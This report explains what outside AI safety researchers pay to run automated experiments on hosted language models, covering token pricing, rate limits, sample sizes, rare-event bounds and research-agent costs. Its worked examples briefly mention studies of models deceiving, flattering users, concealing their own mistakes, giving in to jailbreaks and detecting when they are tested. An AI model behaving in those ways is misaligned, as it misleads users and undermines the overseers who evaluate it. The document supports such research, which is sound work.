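# API pricing, rate limits and research credits as limits on outside automated AI safety research

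## What outside researchers pay for when they query a hosted model

AI safety research studies how AI systems can cause harm and how people might prevent it. Much of it consists of experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers give a model a scenario, record what it writes, and check the record for behavior such as deception or flattery. The most capable models are mostly closed, meaning that their developers, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, run them on their own computers and sell access. University groups and nonprofits pay the developer to use such a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send text to the hosted model and get text back.

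When people designed and ran every experiment themselves, their own hours limited how much of this text they could use. Research agents, which are AI systems that plan, code, run and analyse experiments with little human help, loosen that limit, and developers now sell models for this purpose. On its product page for one of them, *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic recommends the model for research loops in which it measures something, tries a change and measures again. Anthropic adds that in its own testing the model could coordinate hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand, though this is a vendor's claim about its own product. A group that can start a hundred experiments overnight has to consider how much they will cost.

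### Tokens and the bill

Providers charge for text by the token. A token can be a word, part of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. Anthropic's *Pricing* equates one token with roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word, in English. Anthropic estimates that an average web page contains about 2,500 tokens and a 500-kilobyte PDF of a research paper contains about 125,000.

There are two main prices. Input tokens are everything the customer sends: instructions, questions, documents, the earlier part of a conversation. Output tokens are everything the model generates. With prices in dollars per million tokens, the charge for a request is

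cost = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000.

OpenAI charges this way, with a separate, lower rate for cached input, which is text the provider has recently processed and kept. Output costs more than input everywhere, and five times as much on most closed models. The usual explanation is that a model can process a prompt's tokens together but has to generate its reply one token at a time.

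Conversations cost more than their length suggests because each new turn resends the earlier turns as input. If a researcher types 200 tokens per turn and the model answers with 300, then over ten turns the researcher types 2,000 tokens but pays for 24,500 tokens of input.

The larger surprise on a first bill is usually the charge for text that the customer never sees. Most current models generate intermediate text before they answer, in which they break the problem down and try different approaches. OpenAI calls the units of this text reasoning tokens. The API does not return them, but they take up room in the model's context, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that they are billed as output. The practice goes back to OpenAI's o1 models of September 2024, and Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, singled it out at the time as the most interesting thing in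 the documentation. It has since become standard. Google labels its output price as "including thinking tokens", and IntuitionLabs (2026) found the same rule at all four providers it examined. The rule makes sense because the model generates hidden tokens in the same way as visible ones, with the same work for the hardware.

Reasoning tokens can add a lot to a researcher's costs. A reply on OpenAI's developer forum, under the question *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, describes a model that uses 3,000 reasoning tokens to produce a 300-token answer, so the customer pays for about 3,300 output tokens. At $40 per million, that is 13 cents, compared with just over one cent for the visible answer alone. Customers have some control over how much a model reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five settings of reasoning effort, from low to max. But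 a researcher who lowers the effort to save money also changes the experiment, since a model may behave differently when it reasons less.

### List prices in November 2026

The table gives standard prices in US dollars per million tokens. The figures come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, and two November editions of OpenAI's price list: *Flagship models* and an earlier version that still showed the standard rates of OpenAI's two cheapest models. The last row comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, so that others can run it.

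| Model | Developer | Input | Output | Date of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8.00 | $40.00 | 13 Nov 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4.00 | $20.00 | 13 Nov 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | $2.00 | $10.00 | 13 Nov 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | Anthropic | $0.10 | $0.50 | 13 Nov 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | $8.00 | $40.00 | 21 Nov 2026 |
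| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | $2.00 | $10.00 | 21 Nov 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | OpenAI | $1.00 | $5.00 | 6 Nov 2026 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.10 | $0.50 | 6 Nov 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, to 30 November | Google | $2.00 | $10.00 | 30 Nov 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, from 1 December | Google | $4.00 | $20.00 | 30 Nov 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | $3.00 | $15.00 | 30 Nov 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | $1.50 | $7.50 | 30 Nov 2026 |
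| DeepSeek V4 Flash (since retired) | DeepSeek | $0.14 | $0.28 | 23 Aug 2026 |

A price table like this goes out of date within weeks. At the start of October, Anthropic's top public model was Fable 5.1, at $10 and $50, and OpenAI still charged the same for GPT-6 Astra in early November. Both companies then released successors that cost a fifth less. Prices fell further at the bottom of Anthropic's range, where Haiku 5.5 costs a tenth of what Haiku 4.5 did. Google's price for Argon rises when an introductory offer ends, so a group that budgeted for a study in November and ran it in December would pay double.

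DeepSeek's row needs more caution than the others. The cloud vendor Yotta Labs (2026) reports that V4.1 Flash replaced V4 Flash on 10 September at $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output, and twice that at peak hours. The reseller LLM Gateway's listing, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, marks the version on DeepSeek's own service as deactivated since 24 October. The row shows how cheap a hosted open-weight model can be, but anyone planning to use one will need to check the price that day.

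Two models with the same price per token can cost different amounts to run on the same text. Developers split text into tokens differently, and their methods change between model generations. eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* relays a notice from Anthropic that Claude models from 4.7 onward turn the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models did. Models also differ in how long they reason. Older models aren't always cheaper, which can add to the cost of comparing how successive models behave. Anthropic still lists Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 and $75 per million input and output tokens, nearly twice the price of Fable 5.2.

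### Sampling-only access

Customers who pay these prices get sampling-only access, which means they can send prompts and read outputs but cannot train the model or see its internals. A researcher can still write any instructions, invent any scenario, give the model pretend tools and a pretend employer, and change one word and ask again. They can also draw a hundred replies to the same prompt to see how often a rare behaviour occurs, and put the same questions to models from competing developers.

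Paying to query a hosted model does not give researchers access to its weights or its activations, the internal numbers it computes while it processes a text. This rules out most interpretability research, which tries to work out from those numbers how a model arrives at its output. Researchers mostly cannot train the model either. Some safety studies deliberately train a model to misbehave and then test whether a detection method catches it. For a time, customers could do a version of this through fine-tuning, in which the provider trains a hosted model further on the customer's own examples. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users, and the only models still on its fine-tuning list are GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, both of which it marks as deprecated.

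Customers pay in full for a model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says that, for safety, users of o3 and o4-mini see this reasoning only in summarised form. A group that wants to know whether a model's private reasoning matches its public answer therefore has to work from a summary of the reasoning it paid for.

Researchers who pay to sample from a model don't always get that model's answers. Anthropic puts safeguards on Fable 5.2 that flag many queries about biology and cybersecurity and pass them to less capable models (API customers have to configure this fallback themselves). A study of Fable's dangerous capabilities may therefore measure the filter or an older Opus model instead. Security teams and life scientists can apply for adjusted safeguards, so access in these fields depends on Anthropic's approval as well as on money.

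### Three roles in one experiment

Researchers may pay for up to three models in an automated study. The target model is the one whose behaviour they are studying. The judge model grades the target's replies so that researchers don't have to read thousands of them by hand. The research agent designs and runs the study. One model can fill more than one of these roles, but the costs of each role work differently enough to be worth counting separately.

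This example uses a small hypothetical experiment with round token counts. A researcher wants to know whether Claude Fable 5.2 gives in to a false claim more readily when the user says they are an expert. She gives the question to an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5. The agent writes 100 factual questions, each with a mistaken claim attached, in two versions. The user is a stranger in one version and a professor of the subject in the other. The agent then writes a program that sends each of the 200 prompts five times, because a model's replies vary between samples, for a total of 1,000 requests.

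Suppose a researcher sends the target model 1,000 prompts of 300 tokens each, and each reply has 200 visible tokens and 800 hidden reasoning tokens. The 300,000 input tokens cost $2.40 and the million output tokens cost $40, for a total of $42.40. If the researcher had counted only the visible text, she would have expected to pay $10.40.

The program passes each visible reply to the judge, along with the question and a rubric for deciding whether the reply endorsed the false claim. At 1,000 tokens in and 200 out per verdict, grading the whole set with Claude Haiku 5.5 costs 20 cents. The agent then compares how often the target endorsed false claims from strangers and from professors, reads a sample of replies to check the judge's verdicts, and writes a summary.

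Anthropic's published example of a one-hour coding session on Opus 5.5 can serve as an estimate for the agent's own work. The session uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens and costs $0.58, including 8 cents for the hosted session's running time. This is light use for an hour, and reading one research paper of 125,000 tokens would add 50 cents. Without that addition, the session brings the experiment's total to $43.18, of which the target accounts for 98%.

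The proportions hold only for this design. An agent that works for days, or tries several failed approaches before it reaches a usable experiment, can cost more than the queries it sends. A stronger judge would also change the proportions. With the same token counts, Fable 5.2 would cost $16 in that role. The researcher can look for a cheaper agent, and for a cheaper judge if its grades are still reliable, but she has much less freedom to change the target. Using Haiku 5.5 would cut the target's part of the bill from $42.40 to 53 cents, but the finding would then be about Haiku. It is hard to study the most capable models without paying the highest prices on the list.

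### Researchers inside the developers

Unlike outside researchers, safety researchers at Anthropic or OpenAI run experiments on their company's own computing capacity and are limited by how much of it their team can get. They can also study models that the public cannot yet buy, since Anthropic, for example, says it tests its models before release. Another advantage appears in the benchmark results on the Fable 5.2 page, where several of the cybersecurity and protein-design scores for Opus 5.5 come from runs "without safeguards", a configuration that ordinary accounts do not get.

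Developers' published account limits are also rules for customers. OpenAI's *Rate limits* sets out caps on each customer organisation's requests and tokens per minute, and a monthly usage limit that rises with what the organisation has already paid. An employee working on internal systems does not need a payment history to run a large experiment.

Outsiders cannot tell how much less an experiment costs when a developer runs it internally. Developers' price lists show what customers pay, but outsiders cannot use them to work out what it costs to serve a million tokens or what share of capacity safety teams receive. Internal use still has a cost, since a machine running a safety experiment is not serving a customer or training a model. Outsiders can establish only that access works differently for the two groups. An employee needs an allocation from the company, while an outside group needs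 money, an account with high enough rate limits, or research credits, which are prepaid API use that a developer or funder gives to a researcher.

Almost any group can afford the $43 experiment on false claims. A research agent could plausibly propose a thousand experiments of that size, which would cost about $43,000. With GPT-6.2 Astra as the target, at the same prices and token counts, two such experiments would nearly use up the $100 a month that OpenAI allowed its lowest paid tier in September 2026, regardless of the group's budget. A study that depends on reading a closed model's activations can't be done through the API at any price. The obstacle for an outside group therefore varies by study, and may be the price, a cap on use, the supply of credits, or something else.

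## Estimating the cost of an experiment sweep

The experiment on false claims compared two versions of each prompt and cost about $43. Most studies vary several things at once. A sweep is one experiment run over many combinations of prompts, conditions, models and repeated samples. These factors multiply, so a design described in one sentence can require hundreds of thousands of calls. A researcher can estimate the cost fairly closely beforehand if she measures how many tokens a typical call uses.

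### Working out the bill

Estimating the cost of a sweep starts with counting the calls. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often Claude Opus 5.5 conceals its own mistakes. She writes 200 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, and words each one 20 ways so that the result doesn't depend on a single phrasing. She runs every wording under 5 system prompts, which are the standing instructions a company places ahead of a conversation, and samples 10 replies for each combination. That makes 200 × 20 × 5 × 10 = 200,000 calls to the target model. If a judge model grades each reply once, that adds another 200,000 calls.

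She then runs a small pilot to measure how long the calls are. Anthropic provides a way to count a prompt's input tokens before sending it, but the output can be counted only after the model has written it. The pilot makes one call for each of the 200 scenarios, rotating through the wordings and system prompts. She should use the mean length rather than the median, because a few replies with very long reasoning can make up much of the bill. Even if the standard deviation of the lengths equals their mean, the average from 200 calls will usually be within about 14% of the true mean.

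Suppose the target takes 1,500 tokens in and writes 800 out, hidden reasoning included. The judge takes in 2,500 tokens, since it reads the exchange and a rubric, and writes a verdict of 200. The formula for a single request now has to cover every call and every role:

cost = sum over roles of [calls × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)] ÷ 1,000,000.

| Role | Model and price per million tokens (input/output) | Calls | Tokens per call (input/output) | Cost per call | Cost of the sweep |
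|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Claude Opus 5.5, $4/$20 | 200,000 | 1,500/800 | 2.2 cents | $4,400 |
| Judge | Claude Sonnet 5.5, $2/$10 | 200,000 | 2,500/200 | 0.7 cents | $1,400 |
| Total | | 400,000 | | 2.9 cents per graded reply | $5,800 |

These figures use list prices without discounts and exclude the cost of the research agent's own work. Together, the two models process a billion tokens. The pilot costs $5.80, at 2.9 cents per graded reply.

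The same arithmetic shows which changes to the design are expensive. Another 100 output tokens in each of the target's replies would add $400 to the sweep, while another 100 input tokens would add only $80. A sixth system prompt would add 40,000 graded replies, at a cost of $1,160.

The last step is to allow for retries. A program has to repeat a call when it can't read the reply, and the provider charges for both replies. Many of these retries are for judges, because the program expects their verdicts in a fixed format. *LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026) tested how well models search the web and used other models to grade the results. It recorded 14,722 attempts to repair badly formatted output in 40,455 grading operations, or about 36 for every 100. At that rate, and if each repair cost as much as a fresh verdict, the judge in the example would cost about $510 more. A group with no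 record of its own retries might add 10% to the whole estimate, which brings it to $6,380.

The researcher's mistakes can cost more than the models' mistakes. If she finds a flaw in the rubric after the sweep, she can grade the saved replies again for $1,400. If the flaw is in the scenarios, she has to rerun the whole sweep and pay the full $5,800 again. So it's worth reading the pilot's replies, as well as counting their tokens, to catch these flaws before the sweep.

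### How many samples a comparison needs

The 200,000 calls came from multiplying convenient numbers. A better method is to choose the smallest difference worth detecting, then calculate how many calls are needed to detect it. Miller (2024) explains how to do this for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. He treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool, so a difference between two scores may be due to the sample rather than the models.

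For two groups of independent calls, a simple version of his formula is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × V ÷ δ².

Here n is the number of calls per group, or arm, and δ is the smallest difference the researcher wants to detect. V is the variance of the difference between one result from each arm. The two z values come from the normal distribution and set the risk of error. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and aim for an 80% chance of detecting one that does (80% power), which makes the squared term about 7.85. For yes-or-no outcomes with rates p and q, V is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q).

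Distinguishing a rate of 50% from one of 52% takes about 9,800 independent calls per arm, since V is 0.4996 and δ² is 0.0004. The table lists the cost of this comparison and three others, using the same models and token counts as before.

| Rates to tell apart | Independent calls per arm | Cost of both arms, graded |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 385 | $22 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 | $90 |
| 50% and 52% | 9,800 | $570 |
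| 50% and 51% | 39,200 | $2,270 |

Halving the size of the effect an experiment needs to detect quadruples its API cost. A group looking for large effects can spend very little, while one looking for a one-percentage-point effect can spend thousands of dollars on a single comparison.

These figures assume independent calls, and the calls in the example are not independent. Ten replies to the same prompt resemble one another more than ten replies to different prompts do, so the later ones add less information. Statisticians describe the resemblance with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if replies within a group are no more alike than any others and 1 if they are identical. For groups of m replies, dividing the number of calls by the design effect,

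1 + (m − 1)ρ,

gives the number of independent calls they are worth.

Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts. His variances imply a ρ of one third, so with ten replies per prompt the design effect is 1 + 9 × ⅓ = 4. Each system prompt in the example sweep has 200 × 20 × 10 = 40,000 calls, which would then be equivalent to 10,000 independent calls, just enough to detect a difference of two points.

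The wordings also resemble one another. MGSM, a test with 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages, gives a rough idea of how much. Miller measured Anthropic models on it and found a standard error 1.88 times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. This corresponds to a design effect of about 3.5 and a ρ of about 0.28. If rewordings of a scenario are as alike as translations of a maths problem, each arm of the sweep consists of 200 groups of 200 similar calls. The design effect then rises to about 57, and 40,000 calls give only as much information as about 700 independent ones. Two arms of that size would cost $2,320 and could detect a difference of about 7.5 points, which independent calls could do for about $40.

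The researcher can recover much of this loss by pairing. Both arms contain the same scenarios, so she can subtract one rate from the other within each scenario and average the differences. Scenarios that provoke concealment under any system prompt then stop adding noise. The detectable difference falls to about 2.5 points if the scenarios' rates under the two system prompts have a correlation of 0.9, but only to about 5.3 points if the correlation is 0.5. She won't know the correlation until she has some data, and Miller recommends estimating it from whole groups of related questions, with several replies to each.

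Drawing more replies to the same prompts helps much less than adding prompts. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly across prompts, drawing two replies per prompt instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and drawing four cuts it by half, but no number of replies can cut it by more than two thirds. Ten replies per prompt are worth buying when the researcher wants to know each prompt's own rate. If she wants to compare system prompts, she is better off writing more scenarios.

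Some tests can use fewer questions because they don't sample replies. If a model answers a multiple-choice question in its first token, a researcher can read off the probability it assigns to the right answer. In one such example, with paired questions, Miller calculates that it takes 969 questions to detect a difference of three points. His assumed correlation of 0.5 gives a smaller variance than the one he uses, so about 730 questions would be enough. The method doesn't suit models that reason before they answer, and some providers don't give customers the probabilities. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much replies vary, just to reduce noise. Lowering it changes the behaviour under study, and in one of his examples it triples the remaining variance.

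### What it costs to rule out rare behaviour

Safety researchers often care about very rare behaviour. A developer's model may answer millions of people a day, so a failure that occurs once in a million replies can still occur daily. An outside group needs very large samples to study such failures.

If a behaviour has a rate of p, the chance of seeing none of it in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A researcher who sees no events in n samples can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 samples with no events, which cost $660 for the target and $210 for the judge. Ruling out a rate of 1 in a million takes 3 million such samples, which cost $66,000 for the target and $21,000 for the judge.

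Measuring the rate of a rare event costs more than bounding it. To estimate a rate with a standard error of 20% of its value, a researcher needs to see about 25 events. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, that takes 250,000 samples and costs $7,250. If it is 1 in a million, that takes 25 million samples and costs $725,000.

The judge's errors also add to the cost at this scale. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand is accurate enough for most comparisons, but it would produce about 3,000 false positives in 3 million replies. The group would then have to check them by hand or pay to run a stronger model on them.

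A clean result also applies only to the mix of prompts in the test, and the average can be low even if a few prompts are much more dangerous than the rest. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. When they took one reply per request, choosing the most likely token at each step, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The models' ranking also changed, with Llama-3.1-8B looking no worse than Qwen2.5-7B in the single-reply test but answering more of the requests in the larger one.

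That design requires 3.13 million replies per model. On Claude Opus 5.5, with the example's token counts, it would cost about $69,000 without grading and $91,000 with it.

Angell and colleagues found a way to make such measurements with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They build an unsafe version of the target by adding a vector to its activations, which makes harmful replies more common. They then draw replies from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe version. The weighted average estimates the original model's rate of harmful replies. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires changing the model's activations and calculating the probability of whole replies, which sampling-only access doesn't allow, so an outside group studying a closed model has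 to use brute-force sampling. Drawing 10,000 replies to a single prompt would cost about $290, compared with $14.50 for 500.

Extrapolation is another option, and parts of it work through an API. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how often each prompt in a small test set produces the bad behaviour, then keep only the ten prompts with the highest rates. When each rate p is transformed to −log(−log p), these points fall roughly on a straight line against the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extending the line predicts the rate for the worst prompt in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological instructions were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

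Most of those experiments used probabilities read directly from the model, which took one pass per prompt. When Jones and colleagues had to estimate the rates by repeated sampling, they drew 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts, or 500 where too few prompts showed any bad behaviour. At 2.2 cents a reply, the target's replies would cost at least $22,000. There was no added cost for a judge because they searched the replies for keywords. They acknowledge that repeated sampling could make forecasting prohibitively expensive.

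Much of that sampling was for checking the forecasts. A group that wanted only the forecast could sample 1,000 prompts 100 times each for $2,200, whereas sampling 100,000 prompts as often would cost $220,000. The forecast assumes that the test prompts resemble those users will send, and it is based on ten data points. If the behaviour is so rare that none of the 1,000 prompts produces it in 100 tries, the group has no data to fit a line to.

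### How the cost of a conversation grows

So far, each call has contained one prompt and one reply. Many of the behaviours that worry safety researchers appear only over a long exchange or when the model works through a task with tools. In these cases, the program resends the earlier turns with each call, and they make up most of the input.

If each turn adds the same number of tokens, a, to the history, then the first turn has a tokens of input, the second has 2a, and turn T has Ta. The total over T turns is

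a × T(T + 1) ÷ 2.

Suppose a conversation opens with 1,000 tokens and lasts 40 turns. Each later turn adds the model's previous 500-token reply and 500 tokens of new material. The total input is 1,000 × 40 × 41 ÷ 2 = 820,000 tokens, although the history never exceeds 40,000. On Opus 5.5, without caching, the input costs $3.28 and the 20,000 output tokens cost $0.40, for a total of $3.68 per run. A 20-turn run would cost $1.04, so doubling the length makes the conversation about three and a half times as expensive.

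A thousand such conversations would cost $3,680. If the researcher replaced each of the 200,000 calls in her sweep with a 40-turn conversation, the target alone would cost $736,000. Grading would be a small part of the bill because the judge reads each finished transcript only once. With a 1,000-token rubric, a verdict from Sonnet 5.5 would cost about 8.5 cents. If another model plays the user, it also has to reread the history every turn and may cost nearly as much as the target, so the formula should include it as a third role.

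Tools add tokens to a run. Anthropic estimates that the definitions for its browser tools take about 6,600 input tokens per request, which would add $1.06 over 40 turns on Opus 5.5. Anthropic's web search also costs $10 per 1,000 searches, and the search results stay in the history as input for later turns. Researchers who give the model simulated tools in a safety experiment avoid the search fee but still pay for the tool definitions.

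### Checking the method against published figures

Few research papers report what their experiments cost, but Liu and colleagues do. They ran 16 models on 100 web-search tasks each, for 1,600 runs. They then used one set of model calls to check the answers against the web pages the agents cited, and another to find the source of errors in each agent's search. The total cost is the same formula summed over the three roles: agent, checker and reviewer.

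| Part of the study | Input (millions of tokens) | Output (millions of tokens) | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the agents | 2,782.84 | 60.50 | $1,812.30 |
| Checking the answers | 157.17 | 118.48 | $676.66 |
| Reviewing the searches | 102.07 | 44.84 | $454.03 |
| Total | 3,042.07 | 223.82 | $2,942.98 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded all the answers, at $1.32 per million input tokens and $3.96 per million output tokens. Applying the formula to the rounded token counts gives $676.65, a cent below the published figure, which confirms the arithmetic. However, the total is an estimate, not a billed amount. Liu and colleagues recorded the tokens used in grading but reconstructed the agents' token use from saved histories, and they priced everything without caching. They describe the result as an upper scenario.

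The reconstruction also shows how much a small assumption can change the estimate for a long conversation. It is based on an assumed length of 530 tokens for each of about 73,000 agent messages, or 39 million tokens in all. The program resent each message in an average of 34 later requests, so these became 1.3 billion input tokens, nearly half of the agents' total. If the messages actually averaged 265 tokens, the estimate of the agents' input would fall by almost a quarter.

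The average run used 47 model calls and 1.74 million input tokens. The same workload on Opus 5.5 would cost about $7.70 per run, twice as much as the 40-turn conversation. Input tokens made up 90% of the cost of running the agents.

Grading took 38% of the total, partly because the judges wrote long outputs. Checking answers took about 3,900 output tokens per operation, compared with the 200 the example sweep allows for a verdict. At 3,900 tokens per verdict, grading the sweep with Sonnet 5.5 would cost $8,800, twice as much as the target. A researcher who lets the judge reason before deciding should therefore include the judge in the pilot.

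The budget leaves out development experiments, web-search fees, hosting and labour. At Anthropic's rate, the 24,482 searches would have added about $245. The published figures do not show how much the researchers spent on discarded versions of the study, and a group planning a similar study will also have such costs.

*MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu et al., 2026) provides a second check on the formula, since it reports the average tokens and cost per task for agents that operate a Mac. Claude Opus 4.6, working only from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard, used an average of 177,000 input and 4,300 output tokens per task. At list prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the formula gives 99 cents per task, and the paper reports 98. Running all 676 tasks would cost about $660.

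Their results also show why the number of steps alone is a poor guide to cost. When they ran the same model in OpenClaw, a framework that lets it use scripts and ready-made skills, the average number of steps fell from 27 to fewer than 9, and the success rate rose from 39% to 74%. But the cost per task rose to $1.35, because each step took in about 31,000 tokens instead of about 6,500.

### How estimates go wrong

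The estimate depends on accurate token counts, and output tokens are the hardest to predict. A model may reason at greater length about harder scenarios in the full sweep than about those in the pilot. If the target in the example averaged 3,000 output tokens per call instead of 800, the sweep would cost $14,600 instead of $5,800. Reasoning length can also differ between conditions. A system prompt that describes a moral conflict may lead to much longer reasoning than a neutral one, in which case a pilot that covers only the neutral prompt will underestimate the cost.

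Models also differ in how much they write on the same task. In the screenshot-only tests by Fu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took in 127,000 tokens per task, but GPT-5.4 wrote 3,000 tokens and Gemini wrote 19,700. A researcher who applied one model's token counts to the other could be wrong by a factor of six on output. Differences in price and token use together can produce an even larger gap. Liu and colleagues budget $334.61 for 100 web-search runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and $9.82 for the same number with GPT-6 Luna Pro.

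Changes in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, cause a less noticeable error. Newer Claude models split the same text into 30% more tokens, so a group that reused its old counts for the example sweep would expect to pay $5,800 but would pay about $7,540. Liu and colleagues used a single tokenizer to estimate the length of all 16 agents' histories, which is another reason to treat their figure for running the agents as approximate.

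A new pilot for each target model catches most of these errors and costs only a few dollars. For the rest, the researcher can have her program add up the cost of the tokens reported with each reply and stop when the total reaches her budget. She should send the calls in random order, so that if the money runs out after 60% of the sweep, she still has data from every system prompt. Running the five system prompts one at a time would leave her with complete data for three and none for the other two.

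## Estimating the cost of the research agents

The sweep estimates leave out the agent that designs and runs the experiment. In the small study of false claims, the agent's hour of work cost 58 cents, about 1% of the bill. That was a short coding session, but agents in published studies have worked in teams for days, some costing several dollars an hour each. A group planning such a study needs separate estimates for the tokens the agents use in their own work and for the experiments they launch.

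### What an agent spends tokens on

A research agent works in a loop. The model reads its instructions and the history of the session, then writes reasoning and a command. The command returns a result, such as a page of a paper, an error message or a table of scores. The program around the model adds the result to the history and calls the model again. The group pays for the whole history again at every step, and an agent can take hundreds of steps.

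Suppose an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 makes 150 calls in one session. It starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool definitions, and each call adds 1,000 tokens to the history, half from the agent and half from its tools. At list price, the 14.2 million input tokens cost $56.70 and the 75,000 output tokens cost $1.50. The input would cost 68 cents if the model processed each token only once, so nearly all the money is spent on processing the same tokens again in later calls.

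Prompt caching makes rereading cheaper, but the bill still depends on how much the agent keeps in its history. A 125,000-token research paper that stays in the history for 100 calls after the agent first reads it adds $50, whereas a 1,000-token summary would add 40 cents over the same calls. An agent that prints 500 replies of 300 tokens each to read them itself adds 150,000 tokens to every later call. It's cheaper to have a script calculate the rates and print only twenty replies. Writing a 4,000-token program costs only 8 cents, and most of the cost of debugging comes from the extra calls.

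In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) limit rereading by starting a fresh session for each new idea. The research agent keeps a memory file of what it has tried and how each attempt scored. Four other agents survey the literature once, and all the research agents read that survey. If the agent in the example split its 150 calls into five sessions of 30, each opening with an additional 2,000-token memory file, the cost would fall from $58.20 to $23.40.

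### Two studies at Anthropic

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of agents an open problem in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The problem is how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Both models were small open-weight Qwen models. The weak one had about half a billion parameters and the strong one about four billion.

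Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel. Each had its own sandbox, and they shared findings and code through a forum. They proposed training methods, ran them, and submitted predictions to a server that scored them. The score measured how much of the gap the method had closed between the weak teacher (0) and a strong model trained on correct answers (1). Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after a combined 800 hours of work. This cost about $18,000 in computing and API calls, or $22 per agent-hour.

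Finding a method that also works on other data and models could cost more. The best method also worked on maths and coding data, but a second method failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was within the noise.

In the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train small open-weight models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They could train a model for about 30 minutes per proposed method on one GPU, the type of chip used for AI training. A separate program then scored the model on three to five safety tests and rejected methods that damaged its general abilities.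 The best methods reduced all ten behaviours, including on a test the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs roughly $4 per hour in API inference, compared with the $150 per hour they paid human researchers. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, or about $6.40 for each of the around 150 methods scored in a run.

The $4 hourly rate covers only model inference, while the $22 rate also includes the computing for training runs. At $4 per hour, inference for the 800 hours in the earlier study would have cost $3,200 of the $18,000. This is only a rough guide to the split, because the agents in that study used a different model and setup. A budget based on $4 an hour would leave out the GPUs needed for a study that trains models, and $22 an hour would be too high for a study that only queries hosted models.

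The comparison with human pay also needs care, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct one. They asked 28 safety researchers to propose methods and gave each up to eight hours, worth $1,200 at their hourly rate. The agents passed the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours, which would cost at most $128 for a team of five. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas before submitting them, and the agents' result is the best of about 150 noisy scores.

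They also found that agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea. For a group with little money, it may not be worth spending $1,200 on an idea for a team that costs $960. Wen and colleagues did find that giving each of their nine agents a different direction helped, because agents without one soon converged on a few approaches. A group can get that benefit from a short list of directions, without paying for a detailed proposal.

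Researchers at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme ran both studies. An outside group could run similar ones, since Anthropic has released the software for the August study and the models are small enough to train on a rented GPU. It could not repeat an additional experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8, because that required access to the Opus model's weights. The studies give an idea of what agents cost, but not of what it costs to investigate a closed model from outside. For that, a group would have to replace the training runs in its budget with API calls to the target model.

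### Studies closer to outside work

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested research that looks more like sampling-only work. It gave agents the question behind a published paper on language model behaviour, withheld the method and the answer, and checked whether the agents reached the same conclusions as the paper. Some of the questions come from safety research, such as whether models can tell when they are being tested. Most runs finished within an hour.

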